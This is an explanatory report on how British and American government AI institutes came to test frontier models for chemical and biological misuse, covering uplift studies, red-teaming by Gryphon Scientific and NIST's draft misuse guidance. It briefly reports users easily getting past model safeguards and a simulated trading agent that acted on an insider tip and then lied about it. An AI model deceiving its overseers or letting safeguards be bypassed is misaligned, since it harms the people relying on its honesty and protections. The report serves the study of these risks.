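# How chemical and biological testing became a central mission of government AI safety institutes

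## The institutes and what they test

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both originated in decisions made in 2023. Among other things, they test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent this. AI companies run similar tests on their own products, but the institutes exist so that governments have results that do not come from the seller.

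Both bodies have changed their names, so it is simplest to call them the UK institute and the US institute.

### Place in government and names

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate and research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. The US institute is one level further down, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which is part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, titled with the institute's newest name, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems.

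| Country | Name | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023 |
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | since February 2025 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 (announced) to June 2025 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | since autumn 2026 |

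The two bodies had the same name for more than a year, so "AISI" in a document from 2024 can mean either of them. Today it means the British one. The American institute's name changed in 2025, but NIST (2025) announced that the institute would continue to operate within the agency.

The extra S in CAISSI comes from a change in the US government's terminology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that "Super Intelligence" became the preferred term in official documents. An "SI system" on a current NIST page therefore means an AI system, not one with a higher level of ability.

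### Legal status

Neither institute is a regulator, and neither decides whether a company may release a model.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the new body's mission, states that the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It also says the institute's tests would not aim to designate any system as safe, partly because they may miss the limits of what a model can do and may be unable to give assurance that its protections work. Companies would share information with the institute voluntarily. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it has no formal role beyond that.

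The American remit is similar, though less bluntly stated. NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards. It also expects the US institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is not a regulator's usual job.

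US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered, based on their advanced cyber ability and not on their ability in chemistry or biology. The Commerce Department has a consultative role through the director of NIST, and the US institute is not central to the scheme.

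Critics question how voluntary the scheme is in practice. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, warns that participation may come close to mandatory, since a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, goes further, arguing that the administration is regulating which models companies can release. The framework's text would help to settle the matter, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August and had not published it by 10 September. Five days later Marcus wrote that the government had given 132 pages of records to the group Protect Democracy, which had sued for them, and that these revealed the framework only "very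 partly". Even on the critics' reading, the pressure comes from the White House and the security agencies, and nobody in this dispute has shown that the US institute itself can block a release.

### Models, safeguards and chem-bio testing

Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. The American order uses "covered frontier model" for a narrower, official category.

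Many of the abilities that interest the institutes are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. This is common in biology, where advice that helps a vaccine researcher understand a failed experiment could also help someone who wants to cause harm, and both might ask the same question. The UK government put dual-use capabilities first among four areas for early testing, and included biological and chemical science in that area, along with cybercrime, persuasion, disinformation and weapons acquisition. The other areas were harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of the protections around a model, and loss of human control.

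Officials usually group weapons of mass destruction as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Chem-bio testing measures whether a model could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents, and whether the model's safeguards prevent this. NIST says the US institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not radiological or nuclear weapons.

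Safeguards stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are built in by training the model to refuse certain requests, while others are filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Tests of ability and tests of safeguards can give opposite results for the same model, so a reader who has only one result can badly misjudge how dangerous the model is. For example, a very able model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker model with none.

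Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release and needs the developer's agreement, because until then only the developer has the model. The two institutes have done some of this testing together, and NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation among its updates.

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download and run its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). The US institute has assessed several from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, or make users keep its filters on. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, an ability that first appears behind a company's safeguards will soon be available without them. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2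 perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The gap in biology could be different.

### Uplift

Most arguments about chemical and biological testing depend on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as web search.

Suppose, for example, that 200 novices attempt a laboratory task. Of the 100 with web search, 20 succeed, and of the 100 with a model, 30 succeed. The uplift is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points, or 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 as a ratio.

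The ratio and the difference can each mislead without the other. If a model raised successes from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the ratio would be 3, which sounds dramatic, but the difference would be 2 percentage points. A rise from 60 to 70 in 100 is a difference of 10 points, but the ratio is below 1.2. Readers therefore need the starting rate to interpret a claim about uplift.

That 10-point difference could also be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the experiment could not rule out that the model made no difference. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 15 points. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore doesn't show that the model gives no uplift, and often means only that the study was small.

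An experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not is called a human uplift study. It is usually a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to groups at random. If participants could choose, the keener or more skilled might pick the model, and the comparison would reflect their enthusiasm or skill. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. In the abstract, which appears under the title *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, they define the studies as measuring AI's effect on human performance "relative to a status quo".

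The measured uplift depends heavily on which status quo the researchers choose. In the earlier example, 30 in 100 succeeded with the model, an uplift of 10 points over web search. If 5 in 100 succeed with no outside help, the uplift over that group is 25 points. If 28 in 100 succeed with last year's model, the uplift over that model is 2 points. All three figures describe the same model and the same task, so a company, a critic and a newspaper could each accurately report a different one.

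METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured uplift outside biology in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Its researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a piece of software run faster. Participants with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison measures the newer model's uplift over the older one, not either model's uplift over working without AI.

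Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a slow rise in people's success rate. If each of five successive models raises the rate by 3 percentage points, no study will show a gain of more than 3 points, even though the total gain is 15. This comparison is useful for estimating what one more release would add to what people already have. To measure how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, evaluators need a comparison group that uses no AI.

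No official method is settled yet. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft of guidance, and the agency is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### Knowledge, help and intent

Public discussion of AI and weapons tends to treat three separate questions as one: what information a model contains, what a person can do with its help, and how likely anyone is to try. Each question requires different evidence, and an institute can collect only some of it.

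What a model "knows" is shorthand for how well it answers questions. An institute can measure this directly and fairly cheaply by giving the model a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers by computer. The US institute has also put out draft guidance on this for comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST has warned that claims about an AI system's capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured, and gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. Similarly, a high score on biology questions does not establish that a novice using the model could get anything to work in a laboratory.

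Uplift testing measures what a model lets a person do. An institute can estimate this, but the work is slow and somewhat costly because it requires people, time and often a laboratory. The estimate is also indirect. No responsible tester will have volunteers make a weapon, so participants work on harmless tasks that require similar skills, and someone has to judge how well the result applies to making a weapon.

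Users can fail at laboratory work even when a model gives them good answers, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study in which novices had gained little from using models, and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Missing tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier, and newer models could help novices more by giving better advice.

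Testing a model cannot measure how likely anyone is to attempt a chemical or biological attack. Evidence on that comes from intelligence services, the police and the record of past attacks. The US institute coordinates with the intelligence agencies, which may give it access to such evidence.

The same uplift can change the expected number of successful attacks by different amounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five people attempt an attack in a given decade, and that a model raises each one's chance of success from 20% to 30%, an uplift of 10 percentage points. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 1.5. If the model also leads five more people to try, the expected number rises to 3. If nobody would try with or without the model, it stays at zero.

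## How Britain chose chemistry and biology, 2023 to 2024

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September 2023, two months before it became the UK institute. It warned that more capable AI could add to existing dangers. For example, a system that approached human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that got better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. The Taskforce did not mention chemical weapons, but a government discussion paper included them alongside biological weapons the following month.

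The Taskforce had started with a broader purpose. Ministers told Parliament that September that the government had announced £100 million for an expert taskforce to help the country adopt safe AI. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Ministers renamed it on the day of the progress report to acknowledge its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

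The Taskforce also had a deadline, because Britain was to host the first global summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November. When ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair, they made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

Hogarth gave the clearest explanation of the choice to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He called it "a sequencing challenge", in which the Taskforce would take national security risks first and build capacity in other areas in parallel. He said that people in the frontier AI community had started to point to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that failing to get ahead of those problems could lead to large-scale harm. The British state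 also had experts who had spent their careers defending the country against cyber and biological attacks, and he argued that the Taskforce could combine their knowledge with that of its new AI researchers. He added that, in start-ups, a team that tries to do everything at once tends to get nothing done.

In this account, practical reasons matter about as much as the danger. The Taskforce was 11 weeks old and had ten people with real experience of frontier AI. Hogarth mentioned briefings about rising risks, but cited no test results and did not say who gave them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence at the same session, agreed that security was a current issue but wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the work.

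### The advisory board

The Taskforce's advisory board included AI researchers and senior security officials. The researchers were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The security officials were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other initial members were Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

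Three of the board's seven members held national security posts. GCHQ's director gave the board a strong link to cyber expertise, but the members' biographies in the progress report mention no background in biological or chemical weapons. The Taskforce would have to get that knowledge from bodies such as the defence laboratory Dstl or from outside partners.

Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the board also had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she doubted that AI researchers could build good protections by themselves. Hogarth replied that more appointments would follow, and cited Stokes-Lampard as a member who represented neither security nor AI.

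### The partners and what Gryphon had already done

The September report named six outside organisations that would work with the Taskforce. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study risks where AI and cybersecurity meet. ARC Evals, a non-profit that later became METR, had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It would now assess risks from AI just beyond the current frontier, with contributions from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to develop tests of AI's social effects, and the Center for AI Safety would connect the Taskforce with other scientists.

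IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported on 20 October that the Taskforce had taken on Gryphon Scientific, an American life sciences consultancy, and two AI firms, Faculty and Advai, since its September report. Faculty's job, according to CFOtech UK, was to gauge uplift, in this case how far language models could improve the abilities of a novice with bad intentions. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted 11 partners in its second progress report, on 30 October. The last two were Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds software for sharing access to AI systems and data.

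Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that Gryphon had worked with AI companies since February 2023. Anthropic had first asked the firm for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for harmful abilities. Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a person would need to develop a biological weapon. They put each question to the models at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

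The models often made mistakes or invented answers. But they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical questions nearly always. Gryphon then put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer errors, and thought that a study done a year earlier would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

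Those results measured what the models knew. Casagrande also described an experiment, run by RAND with Gryphon, that came closer to testing uplift. Several teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational parts of the plan, but not on the scientific parts. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and acknowledged that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to measure how much models would help an attacker.

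Gryphon had also brought together more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the forms of misuse that most needed preventing, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help with them. It was building tests that developers could run repeatedly on new models.

This work may have influenced the British choice, since Hogarth spoke of warnings from people in the frontier AI community, but no public document shows that it did. The Taskforce had named biosecurity as a concern before it announced Gryphon as a partner, so the partnership probably did not put biology on the agenda, but it did enable a small team of machine learning researchers to test AI models for biological risks.

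The work continued under the UK institute. A notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, shows a contract for Gryphon worth £392,486.78 for research and analysis from 15 January to 8 April 2024. It was a direct award, made without open competition, and officials had increased its dollar value by half when they extended it by four weeks. The sum was small compared with the Taskforce's initial £100 million, but the institute was buying expertise from a firm that also worked for the developers whose models the institute was to check. Few organisations had such expertise in 2023, and the arrangement was a reason for the institute to hire its own scientists.

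### The risk papers of October 2023

In the week before the summit, the UK government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). It put chemical and biological weapons under the heading "Dual Use Science risks", one of three kinds of misuse it covered, alongside cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper also covered loss of control and harms to society, including bias, labour market disruption and a decline in the quality of public information.

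The paper was cautious about biology. It said that models could tailor scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions to a particular user, and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. But it described the effect of current systems on chemical and biological security as "still limited", and noted that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained and that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. It was also unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies had not yet controlled for those tools. The paper's case for concern therefore rested mainly on what models were expected to do in the near future.

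The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew partly on intelligence assessments, judged that digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and impersonation were the most likely and would have the highest impact. It listed instruction in chemical, biological and radiological weapons last among six significant risks. It said the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95% on its scale) continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks. It also said that barriers such as tacit knowledge and access to equipment had been falling, and that generative AI could speed this up.

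Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, listed the dangers in a different order when he presented the analysis on 26 October. He began with the danger that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, followed by terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. The two orders are compatible if the speech ranked dangers by their worst possible outcome and the annex by how likely they were before 2025, but Sunak did not explain his order. Anyone who heard only the speech could easily have thought the government's analysts considered weapons the leading near-term risk.

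Sunak also argued that the state should do the testing because only governments can properly assess risks to national security. A week later, in the policy paper that founded the institute, the UK government argued that such tests need access to very sensitive knowledge. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) added that the tests could have legal consequences for private actors. This argument favours chemistry, biology and cyber over a subject such as bias, which universities can study without access to secrets. It does not apply to all biological testing, however, since Gryphon, a private firm, had been doing some for most of the year.

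### The demonstrations at Bletchley Park

The summit's organisers chose a similar focus. Their guidance for participants, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, covered two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, with help for biological or cyber attacks as the first examples of misuse. The organisers left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to existing international and domestic processes, but said they did not mean to minimise these risks. The summit's programme was somewhat broader and included a roundtable and a demonstration on AI's effects on society.

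The roundtable on misuse covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), it concluded that GPT-4 and equivalent systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. This was a little stronger than the discussion paper, which had left open whether the models offered anything beyond web search.

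On the first day the Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later published summaries of the research, including four findings on misuse:

- Models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks in a cyberattack. Trail of Bits divided an attack into separate tasks, and its experts judged how well models did each one. They did not compare the results with those of people working without a model.
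- In many cases web search and models gave users broadly the same information. In some cases a model could also coach the user and suggest why something had gone wrong, which might give uplift over search. But models were frequently wrong, and could leave a novice worse off.
- Safeguards were weak. In work with Faculty, users got past them immediately with basic methods, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
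- Models' scores on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

The microbiology result is the only figure about biology in the summary. The models went from about 5 correct answers out of 101 to about 61. The margin of error on the later score is about 10 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the rise. The summary omits the questions and the names of the models. It also gives no score for qualified human specialists on the same questions, so a reader cannot tell whether 60% was the level of a student or a professor.

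Models improved by 55 points on the test in two years, and at that rate it would soon be too easy to distinguish between them. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger before building harder tests might have fallen years behind. Gryphon's comparison of older and newer models also showed improvement, though neither exercise could show how much of it would carry over to practical work.

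The institute cautioned that the purpose of the demonstrations "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field and what might come next. Even so, in an answer to Parliament that November, ministers said the demonstrations and the discussion paper had informed the people at the summit, who recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

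### The statement of February 2024

The institute published its approach to testing on 9 February 2024, setting out which risks it would examine first. It did not have the capacity to test every released model.

The institute chose two workstreams on misuse, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyber offence, because both contained risks of "significant large-scale harm if left unchecked". Its other areas of work were societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The Taskforce had already done some work in all of these areas through its partnerships and demonstrations, as the table shows.

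| Area of testing | Partner or lead | Work shown at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: chemistry and biology | Gryphon Scientific | Models' scores on 101 microbiology questions |
| Misuse: cyber | Trail of Bits | Experts' judgements of models on the tasks in a cyberattack |
| Societal impacts | Collective Intelligence Project, then Chris Summerfield of Oxford University | Career advice that varied with parents' wealth |
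| Autonomous systems | METR (formerly ARC Evals), Apollo Research | A simulated trading agent that acted on an insider tip |
| Safeguards | Faculty | Attempts to get past models' protections |

The work outside chemistry and biology was at least as developed. In the career advice study, a model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents and 13% of the time to the same teenager with less affluent parents. Apollo's trading agent bought shares on an illegal tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it afterwards. The institute described both experiments in more detail than anything it had done in biology.

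To be chosen as an initial area, a risk had to be significant and plausible, and the institute or a partner had to have the relevant capability. Chemistry and biology easily met the first condition because a successful attack could kill many people. Plausibility was more open to dispute because the government had judged in October that the current risk was limited, and the institute set no threshold for plausibility. For capability, the institute had Gryphon under contract.

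Because the condition about capability did not measure danger, a serious risk that nobody knew how to test would have to wait, while work on a somewhat smaller one could go ahead if a competent partner was available. This was sensible for a new organisation with about two dozen researchers, but it means that the list of first areas was not a ranking of the dangers of AI. The institute acknowledged that there were other risks outside its initial agenda, and wrote that it would build the capacity to work on them in time.

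By February the institute had also chosen fewer misuse risks than the founding paper had listed three months earlier. It had moved persuasion to its work on autonomous systems, and it had no separate misuse workstreams for large-scale disinformation or weapons acquisition. Radiological and nuclear weapons did not appear either. The institute said it had set its priorities after talking to industry and academia, but it did not explain these changes or why it had added chemistry to the biology in the Taskforce's first report.

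Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report, announced on 5 February that the institute had started pre-deployment testing on models from leading companies. It had more than 20 partners and 23 technical researchers, and hoped to have 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. Hogarth did not say how many of the researchers worked on chemistry and biology, or how the institute divided its budget between areas.

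## How the United States gave the task to a standards agency, 2023 to 2025

Whereas Britain built a new team to test AI models, the United States began by asking an existing agency, NIST, to write guidelines for companies testing their own. NIST has no weapons programme. It ordinarily works on measurement and sets standards that are mostly voluntary for companies. A year later, President Joe Biden made NIST's new institute the government's lead tester for chemical and biological risks, but only for unclassified work.

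### The executive order and the strategic vision

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began. In it he directed the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, to establish guidelines to help developers red-team their models. He also asked for benchmarks to measure harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

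The guidelines were to focus especially on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's first example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, followed by enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

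Biden wanted a guidance document, NIST's normal product, but he defined its subject partly by the help a model could give someone making a weapon. This largely explains how a measurement agency came to work on weapons.

NIST launched the US institute at Biden's direction, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Raimondo published the strategic vision in May 2024, as a second international AI summit opened in Seoul. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread safe practices, and support institutions and cooperation in the field. They could cover almost any risk, and none singled out chemistry or biology. The institute's draft guidance, published two months later, was more specific.

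### The first draft of the guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft of the guidance (NIST AI 800-1), covered deliberate misuse and left out bias, discrimination and false output. It set seven objectives for developers: anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse after release, and be open about all of this.

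A developer would start with a list of threat profiles. Each profile combines a model capability, a type of person who might exploit it, and the harmful task that person might accomplish. The developer would then estimate how much the model would help compared with the other tools that person has, and how often people might try. Finally, it would set the level of risk it considered unacceptable. The institute did not propose a level, so two companies could follow the same guidance, measure the same risk and make opposite decisions about release.

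This draft mentioned chemical and biological weapons mainly as examples, alongside cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. But the institute did explain that chemical and biological risks were hard to assess because information about the weapons may be closely guarded and developers may have no experts of their own. It also warned that an attack may depend on physical infrastructure and materials, so existing controls on materials could matter more than anything a model does. British analysts had made a similar point in October 2023.

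More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to admit that no one could yet measure misuse risk well, and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, accepted the focus on misuse in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but said that accidents, and models whose goals differ from their developers' intentions, would need guidance too.

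### The second draft

The institute published its second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The largest were two long appendices on what NIST called high-priority domains for public safety and national security, one applying the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyber misuse.

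| | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Appendices | Glossary; example safeguards | Glossary; example safeguards; methods of measurement; chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |
| Chemistry and biology | Examples in the main text | A 16-page appendix |
| Comparison with other tools | Part of the impact assessment | A "marginal risk" framework throughout |
| Audience | Mainly the original developer | Mainly the original developer, with advice for eight other groups, from cloud providers to the public |

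Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk from what people could already do. It is close to uplift, but it also includes changes such as an increase in the number of people who might try to cause harm.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute partly addressed the trade association's complaint. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve in full. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. MIRI had less success, since another footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety from the document's scope.

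### What the chemical and biological appendix asks of developers

The appendix follows the order of the work, from identifying the risk to measuring it and then reducing it. Nearly all of it describes steps that organisations "can" or "may" take.

For the first step, the U.S. AI Safety Institute separates states, which may have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer then considers which barriers a model might lower for each of them. These may be technical, such as tacit knowledge, or operational, such as money, equipment and suppliers' checks on customers. The institute also includes motivation, because a model that makes a difficult project look manageable could encourage someone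 to begin it. Developers would prioritise scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much difference the model makes, and how likely it is that the model could overcome the barriers at all.

Companies know their models, but government agencies hold the sensitive information about who might attack and what past attackers have tried. The institute therefore proposed that agencies supply suitable threat profiles and context for the results. NIST is not an intelligence agency, so the proposal depended on other agencies being willing to share what they knew.

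For measurement, the appendix describes four kinds of test:

- Automated benchmarks, usually with hundreds or thousands of questions, which are quick to run on a new model.
- Assistant tasks, in which the model has to give usable guidance on a specific piece of work.
- Assessment by specialists, who judge the model's answers or explore its abilities in open conversation.
- Uplift studies, which researchers can run on paper, at a computer or in a laboratory.

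The institute considered laboratory work the most reliable evidence but also the most demanding, because of its cost, the facilities it needs and its safety risks. It advised developers to replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones of similar technical difficulty. It also recommended an expert baseline, the score of qualified human specialists on the same test. The microbiology result that Britain showed at Bletchley had no such baseline.

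Some of the advice on uplift studies is exacting. A study should have enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. Researchers may also want to look closely at the best performers, since a few people who gain a great deal could be a serious danger even if the average gain is modest. When tests of the same model disagree, developers should err on the side of caution.

The institute suggests a weaker shortcut for a developer without a laboratory, which is to compare its model with one already studied. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives sufficient uplift on a hazardous task, and model B scores significantly lower than A on related questions. The developer of B might then conclude that its risk is manageable, but B could score well below A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be much safer if the studies had shown that A gave little uplift.

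To reduce the risk, the institute sorted AI abilities into three groups by how much legitimate use they have. Help with reading and combining scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. For laboratory assistance, a company might also confirm that the user belongs to a recognised institution. For abilities with almost no legitimate use, it might severely restrict access and monitor continuously. Here too, the developer aims for whatever level of risk it considers acceptable.

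### Objections from Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, commented on both drafts. In September 2024, its main criticism was that the guidance assumed general-purpose models, which answer questions in ordinary language. Its comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, argued that the guidance should also apply explicitly to large models trained on biological data.

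The Center's example was ESM3, a family of protein models released that June. Its developers had trained it on data from 2.78 billion proteins, and the largest version had 98 billion parameters. The Center concluded that ESM3 met every part of the executive order's definition. Its argument was weakest on the phrase about serious risk, where it relied on what such a model might plausibly do and on the precautions the developers had taken. It acknowledged that no public study had measured how much biological models add to the risk of misuse.

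Biological models are also harder to test safely than chatbots. Red teams check whether a chatbot passes on dangerous information that experts already have, but testing a biological model might produce dangerous information that nobody had before, and confirming the result could require a hazardous experiment. The Center therefore wanted developers to use harmless substitutes and to protect the results with better cybersecurity.

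In the January draft, the institute called specialised models an important potential source of risk but left their evaluation out of the appendix. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) replied for the Center in March, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They praised the appendix, repeated the request about biological models, and asked for tests of whether a general-purpose model could help a non-expert use a specialised one.

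Hanke and colleagues also noticed that the institute wanted developers to document how each safeguard would lower the risk, but did not tell them how to measure the effect. They suggested adding groups to uplift studies, each with a differently protected version of the model. In a hypothetical study, if 20 in 100 people succeeded with web search, 30 with an unprotected model and 21 with a protected one, the safeguards would have cut the uplift from 10 percentage points to 1. Without the third group, the developer would know only that the unprotected model raised the success rate.

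Hanke and colleagues' other main worry was that the guidance could itself cause harm. The institute had written that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes for work on dangerous agents. Hanke and colleagues wanted it to recommend outright against working with the dangerous agents, because they thought developers might otherwise feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that a red team's finding was real. They also expected a significant share of harm to come from well-meaning users who received bad advice, a possibility the appendix covered in one sentence.

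### The request for information and the fate of the draft

NIST had already begun separate work on specialised models. On 4 October 2024 it published a request for information, "Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models", and the Center replied on 3 December. The subject was wider than whether a chatbot could coach a novice, because specialised models are used mainly by trained scientists and may produce a molecule or a protein sequence instead of advice. Hanke and colleagues wanted AI 800-1 to refer readers to any guidance that resulted from the request.

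Neither project seems to have produced a finished document. Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists AI 800-1 as a second public draft and has no guidance on specialised models. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that the project was still active as of August 2025, but did not mention a final text. NIST's more recent drafts on benchmarks and uplift cover some of the same topics. The practical loss may be small, since developers can follow a draft and the final version would have been voluntary too.

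### The division of labour in the October 2024 memorandum

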